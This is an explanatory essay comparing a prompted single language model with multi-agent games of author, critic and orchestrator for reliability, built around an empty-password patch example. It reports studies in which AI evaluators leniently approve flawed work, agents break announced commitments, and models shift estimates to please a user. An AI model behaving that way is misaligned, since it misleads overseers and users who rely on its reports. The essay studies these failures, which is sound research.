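# Can Prompting Alone Make a Single Language Model as Reliable as a Multi-Agent Game with Adversarial Checking?

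## The two systems and the dispute between them

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) It writes an answer by drawing one word at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Drawing words this way is called sampling, and its randomness means that the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A model's context is the text it can use when producing the next word. The prompt is the part of the context that a person writes, which includes the question and any instructions for answering it. Attention is the mechanism that weighs the earlier parts of the context when the model produces the next word, so that the model can connect a pronoun late in a document to a name near the beginning.

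Developers who want fewer mistakes from a language model can keep using a single model but give it better instructions, give it more room to think, or have it answer several times and take a vote. Or they can set up a game, in which several model calls have separate contexts and different roles, and rules determine which outputs are kept. The two sides disagree about whether the single model, which is cheaper to run, can ever be as reliable as the game. Defenders of the game think a model answering alone lacks something that no prompt can supply. Their opponents think the game helps mostly by adding computation, and that it is an unnecessarily expensive way to do so.

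### One patch, two systems

Suppose a website lets people log in with an empty password, and someone files a bug report asking for a fix. (This example adapts one in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.) The obvious patch rejects an empty password field but has a hidden bug that still lets through requests omitting the field.

In the single-model system, one prompt contains the bug report, the code and an instruction to write a patch and then check it rigorously. The model writes the patch and the test in the same context. If it took "empty" to mean a blank field when it wrote the patch, it may well do the same when it writes the test, in which case the test passes and the bug ships.

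The developer could also let a single model reason for longer before it answers, or use self-consistency, which means drawing several independent answers from the model and taking the most common one. Voting is simple when the answers are numbers. But two patches seldom match letter for letter, so a vote on patches needs a fixed rule for grouping them, such as grouping patches that behave the same way on the same inputs.

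In the game, an author writes the patch and stakes points on the claim that no request without the right password gets in. A critic, in a separate context, receives the bug report and the patch but none of the author's reasoning, and it scores points by producing a test that the patch fails. An orchestrator, an ordinary program outside the models, passes the messages, runs the tests and applies the rules. For example, if the critic's test sends a request with no password field and the login succeeds, the orchestrator returns the patch to the author. The author loses its stake, and its next claim counts for less. The rules also have to define which tests count, or the critic could win with a test that no patch could pass. If the two agents then read each other's answers and revise or attack them over several rounds, the protocol is a debate.

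*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for comparing single-model and multi-agent systems fairly, distinguishes them by which outputs each model call reads. A thread is a sequence of model calls, each of which reads only the task and that thread's own earlier outputs. One long thread is a single-model system, and so are twenty threads with a fixed vote at the end. If any call reads another thread's output, the system is multi-agent, even if the same model fills every role.

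Under this definition, either system may run tests or use another external verifier, meaning a check that does not depend on a language model's judgment. If the single model had written the missing-field test, the same program could have run it and caught the bug. In this example, the game's advantage is a better chance that one of its agents writes that test.

Adversarial checking needs an agent whose role or payoff is to find errors in another agent's output, and a system can be called "multi-agent" without having one. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2025) argues that most multi-agent systems script the agents' roles through prompts or fine-tuning, and that several amount to a majority vote. A system like that can have ten agents without any of them opposing another, in which case we can learn little about adversarial checking from its results.

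### The case for the game

No canonical text states this argument from start to finish. What follows is a reconstruction, though several of its parts have defenders in print.

1. A language model's answers become reliable only under adversarial pressure (an opponent gains by finding errors), reputation (a record of past correctness changes how much the next answer counts) and binding commitments (the agent cannot withdraw a statement or stake, and the orchestrator enforces it).
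2. Attention within one model supplies none of these. It weighs text that is already in the context.
3. A prompt only adds to that text.
4. So prompting alone cannot make a single model as reliable as a game that has all three.

The best practical support for this side concerns adversarial pressure. An engineer at Anthropic, describing a system that builds whole applications, reported that agents asked to judge their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. Using a separate evaluator helped, but it was also lenient. In early runs it found real problems and then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway. The engineer fixed this by rewriting the evaluator's prompt over several rounds, and found that making a separate evaluator sceptical was far easier than making the author critical of itself. This is one developer's experience, not a controlled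 trial, but it is evidence for separate contexts. It is also evidence that the critic's prompt matters a great deal, which favours the other side.

*TRACE* (2026), a scheme for making agents' decisions auditable, treats debate as a search procedure that can expose assumptions and bring out evidence but cannot certify that a conclusion is true. Certification requires a standard outside the debaters, such as a judge or a formal checker. In the login example, that standard is the test run. Premise 1 leaves out the test, though a good part of the game's reliability may come from it.

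The idea of binding commitments is older than language models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes credible commitments as a remedy for joint projects in which one party cannot trust another to do its part, because of bad incentives or incompetence. Adding agents does not create such commitments. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play repeated games in which each agent planned in private, announced an action and then acted. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, and the same model was perfectly honest in one game but almost always deviated from its announcements in another. The orchestrator's rules must therefore bind the agent that wrote the login patch, because its own promise is not enough.

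The argument also has a gap in its logic. Even if attention supplies none of the three pressures, it doesn't follow that a single model is less reliable, unless nothing else could make it as reliable. Premise 1 asserts this with the word "only". As a general claim about machines it is false, since a pocket calculator is reliable with no opponent, no reputation and nothing at stake. Language models may be different, because their errors are hard to foresee and they produce fluent defenses of those errors. But then the premise is an empirical claim about language models, and it needs experiments to support it. A more modest version would say that the three pressures raise reliability by more than prompting can for the same money. That version is more worth debating because a test could show it to be false.

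### The case for the single model

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi comes closest to stating the opposing argument, although the last step below goes further than *PACE* does.

1. A game makes many model calls, so a comparison with one pass of one model credits the game with all the extra computation.
2. Most of the game's gain comes from that computation. Little of it comes from what the agents tell one another.
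3. A single model can spend the computation more cheaply, by thinking longer or by sampling and voting.
4. So the game is not worth its cost.

A line of arithmetic from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes premise 2 precise. Write G for the game's accuracy, S for the accuracy of a single pass, and F for the accuracy of the best single-model system that stays within the game's budget. Then

G − S = (G − F) + (F − S).

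The last bracket is the gain from computation without any communication, and the bracket before it is what the game adds. Suppose the game scores 80% and a single pass scores 70%. If the best single-model system on the same budget reaches 79%, nine of the ten points came from computation. If it reaches 82%, the game did harm. F, the score of that best system, cannot be observed directly, because someone may always find a better one. Any actual baseline within the game's budget can therefore overstate what the game adds but cannot understate it. Published comparisons support Premise 2. In the *PACE* audit of nine studies, 53 of 123 leads over a single pass vanished against a sampled baseline, but that count pools many designs and does not isolate the effect of a critic with a reason to find errors.

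There is a theoretical reason to expect premise 2 to hold in some settings. If all agents start from the same evidence, their messages cannot add information about the answer beyond what that evidence contains. Exchanging messages can still help as a way of applying computation to the evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi limits this result to systems without outside feedback. The login game does have outside feedback, because when the orchestrator runs the critic's test, the result gives all the agents information that was not in the bug report.

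Premise 3 rests on the fact that agents in a debate use tokens to read each other's messages as well as to write their own answers. Suppose three agents debate for two rounds, each reads the other two agents' latest answers before the second round, and an answer is as long as the question. By the *PACE* formula, the six model calls use as many tokens as nine independent samples. The gap between the number of calls and the equivalent number of samples widens with more agents, because each one has more to read.

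*MAS-PromptBench* (2026) applied an automatic prompt optimiser to single agents and to multi-agent systems. The single agents improved on all five tasks. The effect on the multi-agent systems ranged from large gains to severe losses, depending on the task and on how the agents were connected. So prompting can improve a single model's performance, but a multi-agent game also depends on its prompts, and changing them can make it perform worse.

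The conclusion is less certain than the premises, because "worth its cost" depends on how serious a mistake would be, as well as on the model and the task. When the engineer at Anthropic asked for a tool for making video games, the multi-agent version cost over 20 times as much as the single agent. The single agent's product looked fine, but its play mode did not work, while the multi-agent version's did. This comparison used one prompt and made no attempt to give the single agent an equal budget. The multi-agent system also had a planning agent, so the difference can't be attributed to the critic alone. With the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary overhead on tasks the model handled well alone, but it still caught real faults on harder parts of the build.

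### What "reliable" means

Both sides argue about reliability without defining it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, where safety means how bad the failures are. It keeps accuracy separate. But most people who argue about prompting and games are talking about accuracy, so it belongs among the four measures that matter here.

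**Accuracy** is the share of tasks that a system gets right.

**Repeated success** is the chance that a system gets the same task right on every one of k attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), a test built around customer-service tasks, introduced this measure as pass^k and averages it over tasks. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. This figure assumes that every task is equally hard, so the system could fail on any of them. A system that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth also has 90% accuracy, but its pass^8 is 90% because it fails on the same tasks every time.

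**Calibration** means that stated confidence matches the rate of being right. For example, of the patches a system gives an 80% chance of being safe, 80% should be safe. But a system that is right nine times in ten and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help the developer decide which patch to inspect. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures.

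**Stability** means that irrelevant changes in wording don't change the answer. The login patch, for example, should be the same whether the report says "blank" or "empty". Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a harmless sentence in front of each question, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before a subtraction problem about visitors to a palace, and measured how much the answers changed. Answers that changed less were more often correct. On the subtraction-style problems, their stability score ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 92% of the time, against 86% for agreement among repeated samples. But a model can also give a wrong answer consistently, and on high-school statistics the score ranked the right answer higher only 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

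These measures can improve at different rates. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years and found that calibration had improved noticeably while consistency had improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Whether voting makes a model more reliable can also depend on the measure. Suppose a model answers one yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, so its accuracy is 50%. If it instead takes a majority vote over five independent samples, those rates become about 94% and 6%. Accuracy is still 50%, but pass^8 rises from roughly 8% to 31%.

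"As reliable as" also needs a margin, because no two systems score exactly the same. The claim has to be that the single model falls short of the game by no more than a stated amount, which statisticians call non-inferiority. If the game gets 92% of patches right and the single model gets 90%, the single model is as reliable under a three-point margin but not under a one-point margin. A margin set for one measure doesn't carry over to another. If tasks are equally hard and attempts are independent, that two-point gap in accuracy becomes a gap of about eight points in pass^8, 51% against 43%. The difference may not matter to someone who wants a single patch and will read it before using it, but it probably should matter to a company that lets the system change its login code every week without review.

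## What a single model could do in principle

One premise of the case for the game is that attention supplies no opponent, reputation or binding commitment. Taken literally, this is true, because attention computes a weighted average that has no term for an opponent or a stake. Essentially all current language models are transformers, neural networks that alternate attention layers with layers that process each word separately. At each position, an attention layer scores all the words so far for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the words' numerical descriptions. The output at position i is the sum of a_ij × v_j over all positions j up to i, where v_j describes word j and a_ij is its weight.

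If the author and the critic in the login example are copies of one model, both run the same calculation with the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that these stay fixed while the model answers. So losing points doesn't change anything inside the critic's model. The loss can matter only through text the critic reads later or something the orchestrator does. If the game is more reliable than the single model, the difference must come from who sees which text, what the orchestrator enforces, or what training rewarded, rather than from attention.

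### Prompt, orchestrator or training

A prompt can describe all three ingredients: a rival that earns points for every bug, a record of 14 passes in the model's last 20 patches, and a rule that the first answer is final. This may well change what the model writes, but nothing forces the model to comply. La Malfa and colleagues discuss Camel, a system in which two language models work on a task by prompting each other. Its developers found that the models sometimes swapped roles by accident or got stuck exchanging messages endlessly. Commitments have the same weakness. A language model can't delete words from its context, so "this patch is final" stays on the record, but the model can still contradict it in the next line.

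An orchestrator can enforce its rules whatever the models write. For example, it can refuse a second submission or scale an agent's vote by its record. Some of these rules work just as well with a single model. The orchestrator can hold the model to its first answer, and it can send a person the kinds of bugs the model has often failed on. But scaling votes by record is much less useful when every vote comes from the same model with the same prompt, because every vote then has the same record. And once the orchestrator hands the patch to a critic in a separate context, the system is by definition a game.

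That leaves training, where La Malfa and colleagues criticize current multi-agent systems. They argue that developers train language models in isolation, to respond to users and not to one another, and that apparent cooperation comes from the orchestrator or from pasting one model's output into another's prompt. They cite a survey that attributed 37% of failures in such systems to misalignment or poor coordination between agents. The agents also seldom run independently of one another. La Malfa and colleagues cite a list of more than 1,400 articles in the field, but they identified only 22 works that model or discuss agents acting asynchronously. They want training to include cooperation and competition. They also present the opposing view that ordinary models with a simple orchestrator are enough, and that the large companies' agent tools already work this way.

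Whoever is right, the critique weakens one common defence of the game. If a critic's hostility comes from a sentence in its prompt, a single model's prompt can include the same sentence, so the critic's advantage must come from its separate context or the rules of the game. If training has made the critic good at finding faults, a single model with the same parameters has that skill too, although it may use it less on its own work.

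### Expressive power

The premise could also mean that a single transformer can't perform the same computation as a game, which is a stronger claim. Fairly detailed research on what transformers can compute doesn't support it.

A model that answers immediately is limited because it has a fixed number of layers, so the number of steps it can perform one after another doesn't grow with the length of the question. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, it can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve. Step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, lifts this limit because the model feeds each word it writes back into its input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that if the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the question's length, transformers can solve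 exactly the problems in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Kolaitis and Sengupta outline how such proofs work. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that moves a head along a tape, reading and writing symbols. A transformer can imitate one by writing down every step the machine takes. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the moves so far to get the head's position, looks for the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then. This record, the chain of thought, serves as the machine's memory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that T steps are enough to compute anything a circuit of size T can. According to *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026), even a small increase in the number of steps strictly enlarges the set of problems that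 transformers can solve.

If the model calls, the messages and the orchestrator's rules together take polynomial time, then some transformer can reproduce the whole game in a single context, given the same random draws. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the agents are copies of one transformer, a single agent can do the same work in the same total number of steps, up to a constant factor. The single agent writes a label for the agent whose turn it is, attends only to that agent's words, writes the word that agent would have written, and then works out whose turn comes next.

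A single agent is slower because it can't work in parallel. One task that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues analyse is parity, deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. A single agent has to work through the string more or less bit by bit. If w agents divide N bits equally and then combine their results in pairs, the longest chain of dependent steps is about N/w + log₂ w. With 1,024 bits and 32 agents, that is about 37 steps instead of 1,024, ignoring constant factors. A single model can't make up the difference by taking a majority vote over short samples, because if each sample reasons for only about log N steps, the number of samples needed to get parity right grows faster than any power of N. For a task like this, a single model should therefore use its compute on one long chain of thought.

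These results are about agents that each read a different part of a long input, which is not how the login game works. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues say that debate and voting can reduce random errors but don't extend what a system can compute in the worst case. They leave adversarial games to future work.

These proofs allow a new transformer for every task, whereas the dispute is about prompting a model that already exists. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to that question by constructing one finite transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. The prompt is in effect a program, a list of simple instructions such as "move left" or "write 1", and the transformer executes it by recording each step in its chain of thought. So the fact that a prompt "only adds text" is not a limit in principle. For this transformer, there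 is a prompt that encodes the login game's rules and the agents that play by them.

But Qiu and colleagues built their transformer by hand and assumed that it calculates exactly. A trained model makes mistakes. If it simulated the game and applied each rule correctly 99.9% of the time, independently, its chance of applying 1,000 rules without a mistake would be about 37%. An orchestrator instead executes those rules in ordinary code. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central challenge for the field is connecting the formal results to the behaviour of real trained models. The results on expressive power therefore give no reason to think a single model must be less reliable than a game, but they don't show whether any prompt will make an existing model as reliable.

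### Whether messages add information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, go further and argue that, with the same budget of thinking tokens, dividing the work among agents should, if anything, make the results worse. Their argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing data can't increase the information they contain about anything else.

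Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context available to a single model, and M the messages that the agents compute from C. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures, in bits, how much reading C reduces uncertainty about Y. Since M depends on Y only through C,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Tran and Kiela connect information to error rates by considering any rule for answering from M. Someone who has C can generate M from it just as the agents did, apply the same rule, and be wrong exactly as often. They may also have better rules that use C directly. So the lowest possible error rate for someone who reads C is no higher than for someone who reads only M.

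If a yes-or-no question's two answers are equally likely beforehand and C determines which is correct, C carries one bit of information about the answer. If the agents' summary points to the wrong answer 10% of the time, it carries about 0.53 bits. The best possible reader would never be wrong given C, but would be wrong 10% of the time given only the summary.

This comparison suits a pipeline in which the last agent sees only summaries. It doesn't suit the login game so well, because the critic there reads the bug report as well as the patch. The result from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi on which the case for the single model draws does cover agents who keep the original evidence. Let X_shared be the evidence that every agent receives, and let X_1 to X_K be the parts that only one agent receives. Suppose the private parts reveal nothing more about the answer to someone who already has the shared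 evidence:

I(Y; X_1, …, X_K | X_shared) = 0.

If the agents all have the same evidence, their conversation can't reveal anything more about Y than that evidence does. They produce the transcript from the evidence and from random draws unrelated to Y. By the data processing inequality, an ideal reader who has both the evidence and the transcript therefore does exactly as well as one who has only the evidence.

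The condition treats the private parts jointly, and an example from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows why it has to. Three agents each hold the result of one fair coin flip, written as 0 or 1. The answer is the exclusive-or of the three bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. An agent that knows only one or two of the bits can do no better than guess, because the unknown bits are equally likely to make the answer 0 or 1. An agent that receives the other two bits as messages can compute the answer, so its accuracy rises from 50% to 100%.

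But a single model that received all three bits at the start would also be right every time. Private evidence favours the game only if the evidence can't all be put in a single context, for example because it is confidential or too long. The agents also have to disclose what they know and combine it correctly. In the *PACE* experiment on split evidence, they did far worse than a single model that had all the evidence.

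### Limits of the information argument

Both proofs are about ideal readers, which language models are not. For example, an encrypted message may contain everything an eavesdropper wants to know, but only an eavesdropper with enough computing power can extract it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore proposes measuring information by the predictions that a computationally limited reader can make. On this measure, computation can create usable information, which violates the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) interprets the same point differently, saying that processing only makes existing information easier to use and so does not violate the inequality.

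On both accounts, if the critic writes "try a request with no password field", an ideal reader of the bug report and the code learns nothing new, but the author may learn a lot. The author might also have arrived at the same sentence by thinking for longer. So the objection removes the single model's guarantee but does not establish one for the game. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi accepts this and says the proposition does not rank debate against self-consistency when both use the same number of tokens.

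Tran and Kiela acknowledge a further limit, that a model may use its context badly. If C* is what the model effectively gets out of a long or noisy context, the theorem still guarantees that I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), but not that I(Y; C*) ≥ I(Y; M). When they replaced 30% of the context with random tokens, the single model still outperformed a chain of agents, but at 70% the chain did better. Adding irrelevant sentences did not reverse the order.

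A single model can also struggle with long inputs. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues asked Llama models to find one fact in a long document. A majority vote among samples that each read the whole document became less accurate as the document grew, while agents that each read one piece did not. This advantage comes from dividing up the work rather than from adversarial checking, and a model that handles long contexts better would gain less from it.

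The argument also fails when the messages don't come from C alone. A critic with different parameters may have learned in training how a web framework treats a missing field, even though the context doesn't mention it. A separate advantage is that it may make different mistakes from the author's. The test run in the login game brings in outside information too, because its result may depend on server settings that aren't in the bug report or the code.

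Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also works out how good a verifier has to be. Let p be the share of answers that are right before a round of revision, r the chance that revision corrects a wrong answer, and s the chance that it spoils a right one. Without a verifier, accuracy changes by

(1 − p)r − ps.

If p is 80%, r is 20% and s is 10%, accuracy falls by four points. A wrong answer is twice as likely to be corrected as a right answer is to be spoiled, but there are four times as many right answers. With a verifier that accepts 90% of the good edits and 10% of the bad ones, the change in accuracy becomes 0.9(1 − p)r − 0.1ps, a gain of 2.8 points. Since a single model can use the same verifier, a separate critic is worth having only if it produces a higher r or a lower s than the model does when reviewing its own work.

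### One context or two

When a single model writes a patch and then criticises it, it generates every word of the criticism with the full reasoning behind the patch still in its context. A prompt can tell the model to ignore that reasoning but cannot remove it. A critic in a separate context need not receive the reasoning, and would lose most of its independence if the orchestrator sent it.

Hiding the author's reasoning from the critic might help a real model a good deal, although an ideal reader could simply disregard it. If the author misread "empty", its reasoning probably repeats the misreading several times, and a critic that reads it may be more likely to test only for blank fields. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues avoid this problem when they turn many agents into one, but only because they design a transformer whose attention shuts out the other agents' words. A prompt can't guarantee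 that in a model that is already trained. Hiding the reasoning can also do harm, because the author may have noted a doubt there that the critic could follow up. We would need experiments to find out which effect is larger.

A single-model system can also get some of the benefit of separate contexts. The orchestrator could request a patch in one thread, request tests in another thread that sees only the bug report, and then run the tests on the patch. Neither thread reads the other's output, so this is still a single-model system under the *PACE* definition. The tests can't pick up a misreading from the reasoning behind the patch, although the model may misread the report the same way in both threads. But the test-writing thread never sees the patch, so it can only guess at the patch's weaknesses. The critic in the game can see that the patch checks only for a blank field and write a test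 that exploits this.

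## Building the strongest single-model system

A fair test compares the game with the best single-model system that can run on the same budget. A developer can try at least six improvements before adding a second agent. They are, roughly in order of increasing compute, a clear task statement with worked examples, an instruction to try several approaches and verify the result, a larger thinking budget, a second pass that reviews the draft, a panel of roles simulated in one context, and several samples with a vote. Some of these can lower accuracy, depending on the model and the task, so it is worth trying each one on practice tasks and keeping only what helps. The practice tasks shouldn't appear in the final comparison, because that would give the single model an unfair advantage.

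### The task statement and worked examples

The first step is to write a clear task statement, because every later step depends on it. If the prompt only asks for a fix to the empty-password bug, the model has to decide what "empty" means, and a model that answers twenty times may misread it twenty times. A better prompt lists the kinds of request that must fail and includes an old bug report with a good patch and its tests. But a prompt can only clear up ambiguities the developer has noticed. If the developer already knows about requests with no password field and mentions them, that does part of the task for the model, so the game's agents should get the same hint for a fair comparison.

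Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, measured how much worked examples matter. They tested ChatGPT-3.5, now several generations old, on common sense, school mathematics and logic questions, comparing a single agent with discussion methods that used up to six agents and three rounds. Without worked examples, the single agent averaged 67.4% and the best discussion method 71.7%. With them, the single agent averaged 75.4% and the best discussion method 74.5%. (The paper prints 75.63% for the single agent, but its scores on the three tasks average 75.36%.) Two of the tasks had only 100 questions each, so the result with examples is best read as a tie.

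The logic task suggests why. Its possible answers were "true", "false" and "unknown", and models often confused "false" with "unknown". Describing the question in detail raised the single agent's score from 70.2% to 73.3%, though a six-agent debate given the same description still beat it by three points. When Wang and colleagues also described the answer format, the single agent reached 73.9% without any worked example, ahead of every discussion method given the same prompt. So their summary, that discussion wins when the prompt has no examples, doesn't hold for every prompt. Discussion seems to help partly by making up for instructions missing from the prompt.

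The most adversarial method, in which two agents argued opposite sides before a judge, had the worst average with and without examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that forcing agents to disagree brought irrelevant material into the discussion. They also found cases in which a judge chose the wrong answer, or an agent dropped a right answer after reading wrong ones. But these debaters had no tests to run and no reward for finding a real error, so the result is weak evidence about the login game.

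A task statement can also do harm by revealing which answer the developer wants. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models a dataset of hospital prices before and after a merger. They had generated the data themselves, so they knew the right answer. Prices rose gradually in three of the six departments, and by the end the average increase across all six was about 4.2%. They used three prompts. The first neutrally asked the model to determine the merger's effect. In the second, the user wanted to show that hospitals raise prices after a merger, and in the third, that they do not. Allen and Peterson ran each model with each prompt 15 or 30 times and repeated the experiment with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for a total of 2,160 responses.

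They measured how much of a model's neutral estimate disappeared when the user wanted no effect. If N is the average estimate under the neutral prompt and P the average under the prompt that wants no effect, then

compliance = (N − P) / N.

A model that estimates 2% under the neutral prompt and 0.5% when the user wants no effect has a compliance of 75%. Allen and Peterson calculated compliance for each department and averaged the results. The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt often changed their estimates the most. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply when the user wanted no effect.

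I trust the shift more than the general trade-off between accuracy and steadiness, which is based on 14 models and one kind of statistical problem.

The ratio is also unstable for a model whose neutral estimate is close to zero. The data allow more than one defensible estimate, since a sound analysis that pools all departments and months gives about 2%. A change of method could therefore explain some of the movement, but not a move all the way to zero.

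For the login patch, "confirm that this patch is safe" is the same kind of cue. Taking more samples won't remove its effect, because every sample uses the same prompt and the estimates shift in one direction. Allen and Peterson suggest asking the question in confirming, disconfirming and neutral forms and checking whether the conclusion stays the same. A single-model system can do this in separate threads. The game has a similar problem, because a prompt that rewards a critic for finding bugs also cues it to look for a particular answer.

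### Verification and room to think

The next two improvements usually come together, because a model needs room to check its work. In the login example, the prompt could ask for two patches that work in different ways and a list of requests that they handle differently. This can expose a bug that neither patch reveals alone, but the second patch may also repeat the first one's mistake.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested verification and extra room together and compared the combination with debate. They used three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and two tests. GSM-Hard replaces the numbers in school mathematics problems with large, unusual ones. MMLU-Hard has multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics, formal logic and accounting. Qwen answered 1,017 questions on GSM-Hard, and every other pairing of model and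 test used 100. They ran everything three times.

In the simplest condition, the model gave one short answer and was instructed to use at most four lines. In the extended condition, it could write up to ten times as much and was instructed to reason carefully and verify the result. In isolated self-correction, ten copies of the model answered separately, each revised its own answer twice without seeing the others, and a vote decided the final answer. This still counts as a single-model system despite the ten copies. Debate worked the same way, except that each copy read the other nine copies' answers and reasoning before each revision.

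The table gives the accuracy in each condition, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets.

| Test and model | One short answer | One extended answer | Isolated self-correction | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6% (207) | 43.5% (630) | 61.0% (5,396) | 58.8% (18,240) |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7% (760) | 18.7% (1,543) | 48.3% (10,707) | 20.7% (23,816) |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7% (252) | 40.0% (1,109) | 41.0% (5,335) | 39.3% (17,809) |
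| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3% (253) | 66.7% (619) | 66.7% (6,170) | 60.7% (17,401) |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7% (786) | 70.0% (1,536) | 65.3% (12,831) | 62.0% (28,631) |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0% (290) | 46.7% (1,408) | 47.7% (7,009) | 45.0% (18,723) |

On MMLU-Hard, one extended answer from Qwen beat debate by six points, and debate used enough tokens for 28 such answers. On GSM-Hard, however, Qwen's extended answer was about 15 points behind debate. The GSM-Hard result contradicts Bertalanič and Fortuna's claim that extended answers were comparable to debate or better across all models.

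The extended prompt also appears to have lowered Ministral's score on GSM-Hard, from 24.7% to 18.7%. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that the instruction to verify confused the model. Chance may explain part of the drop, because the margin of error on the short answer's score was 4.9 points. That margin is probably too narrow, since it counts three runs on the same 100 questions as 300 separate questions.

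The gains also need some discounting, because some of the improvement must come from lifting the four-line limit, which few developers would impose. The extended prompt also used different wording, so the gains can't all be credited to the extra tokens. None of the models used its full allowance, so raising a limit doesn't guarantee longer reasoning. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe the prompt as asking for multiple approaches, but the versions they print contain instructions only for careful reasoning and verification, so their results don't show whether trying several approaches helps.

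### A second pass over the draft

In a second pass, the model checks its finished draft for mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the standard early warning about this step. Later researchers cite it for the finding that a model gives poor feedback on its own reasoning unless an external signal indicates whether the answer was right.

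When a model misses an error, it may lack the knowledge to find it, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contained a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the wrong answer stood at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. If A_user and A_own are the shares of questions on which the model still reached the right answer, then

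blind spot = 1 − A_own / A_user.

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, and Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In most of the ordinary training sets he examined, the typical example contained no words that might introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Training one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in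 its own replies. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, slightly more than with thinking on. But adding "Wait" requires the developer to write part of the model's reply, which most commercial models don't allow.

These figures probably overstate what a second pass will do for a real draft. Every item in Tsui's main tests contained an error, so the tests can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. He also inserted the errors himself. When he presented models' own errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They knew enough to catch at least that share, but it is unclear how many of the rest they could have caught.

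Tsui notes that a multi-agent system may partly remove the blind spot, because one agent's output reaches the next as outside input. This supports using a separate critic, but mainly for older models, since reasoning models had a small blind spot and some corrected their own errors better than the user's. For other models, a developer could quote the draft back in the same thread as if the user had written it. This might not work as well as in Tsui's test, because the original draft would still be in the model's earlier reply.

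Reviewing a draft repeatedly can also make it worse. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites work on ReVISE, a method that trains a model to verify its own answers. In that work, self-refinement sometimes lowered output quality. In the isolated self-correction experiment, Qwen abandoned 6.2% of its correct answers on GSM-Hard in the last round. A second pass is safer when the model has new information to use. For the login patch, the orchestrator can run the model's tests and return the results before asking for a revision.

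### A panel in one context

A single model can also play several parts in turn. The prompt might ask for a patch by a web developer, objections from a security engineer and a final version that answers them. *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced one such method, Solo Performance Prompting. On tasks that included creative writing built around trivia and a version of the word game Codenames, it beat ordinary prompting, step-by-step prompting and Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. The paper acknowledges that a model given a detailed persona can still answer wrongly, and that it is unclear how much a persona improves the model's knowledge of a subject. A security engineer persona may help the model use what it already knows about security, but it can't add new knowledge.

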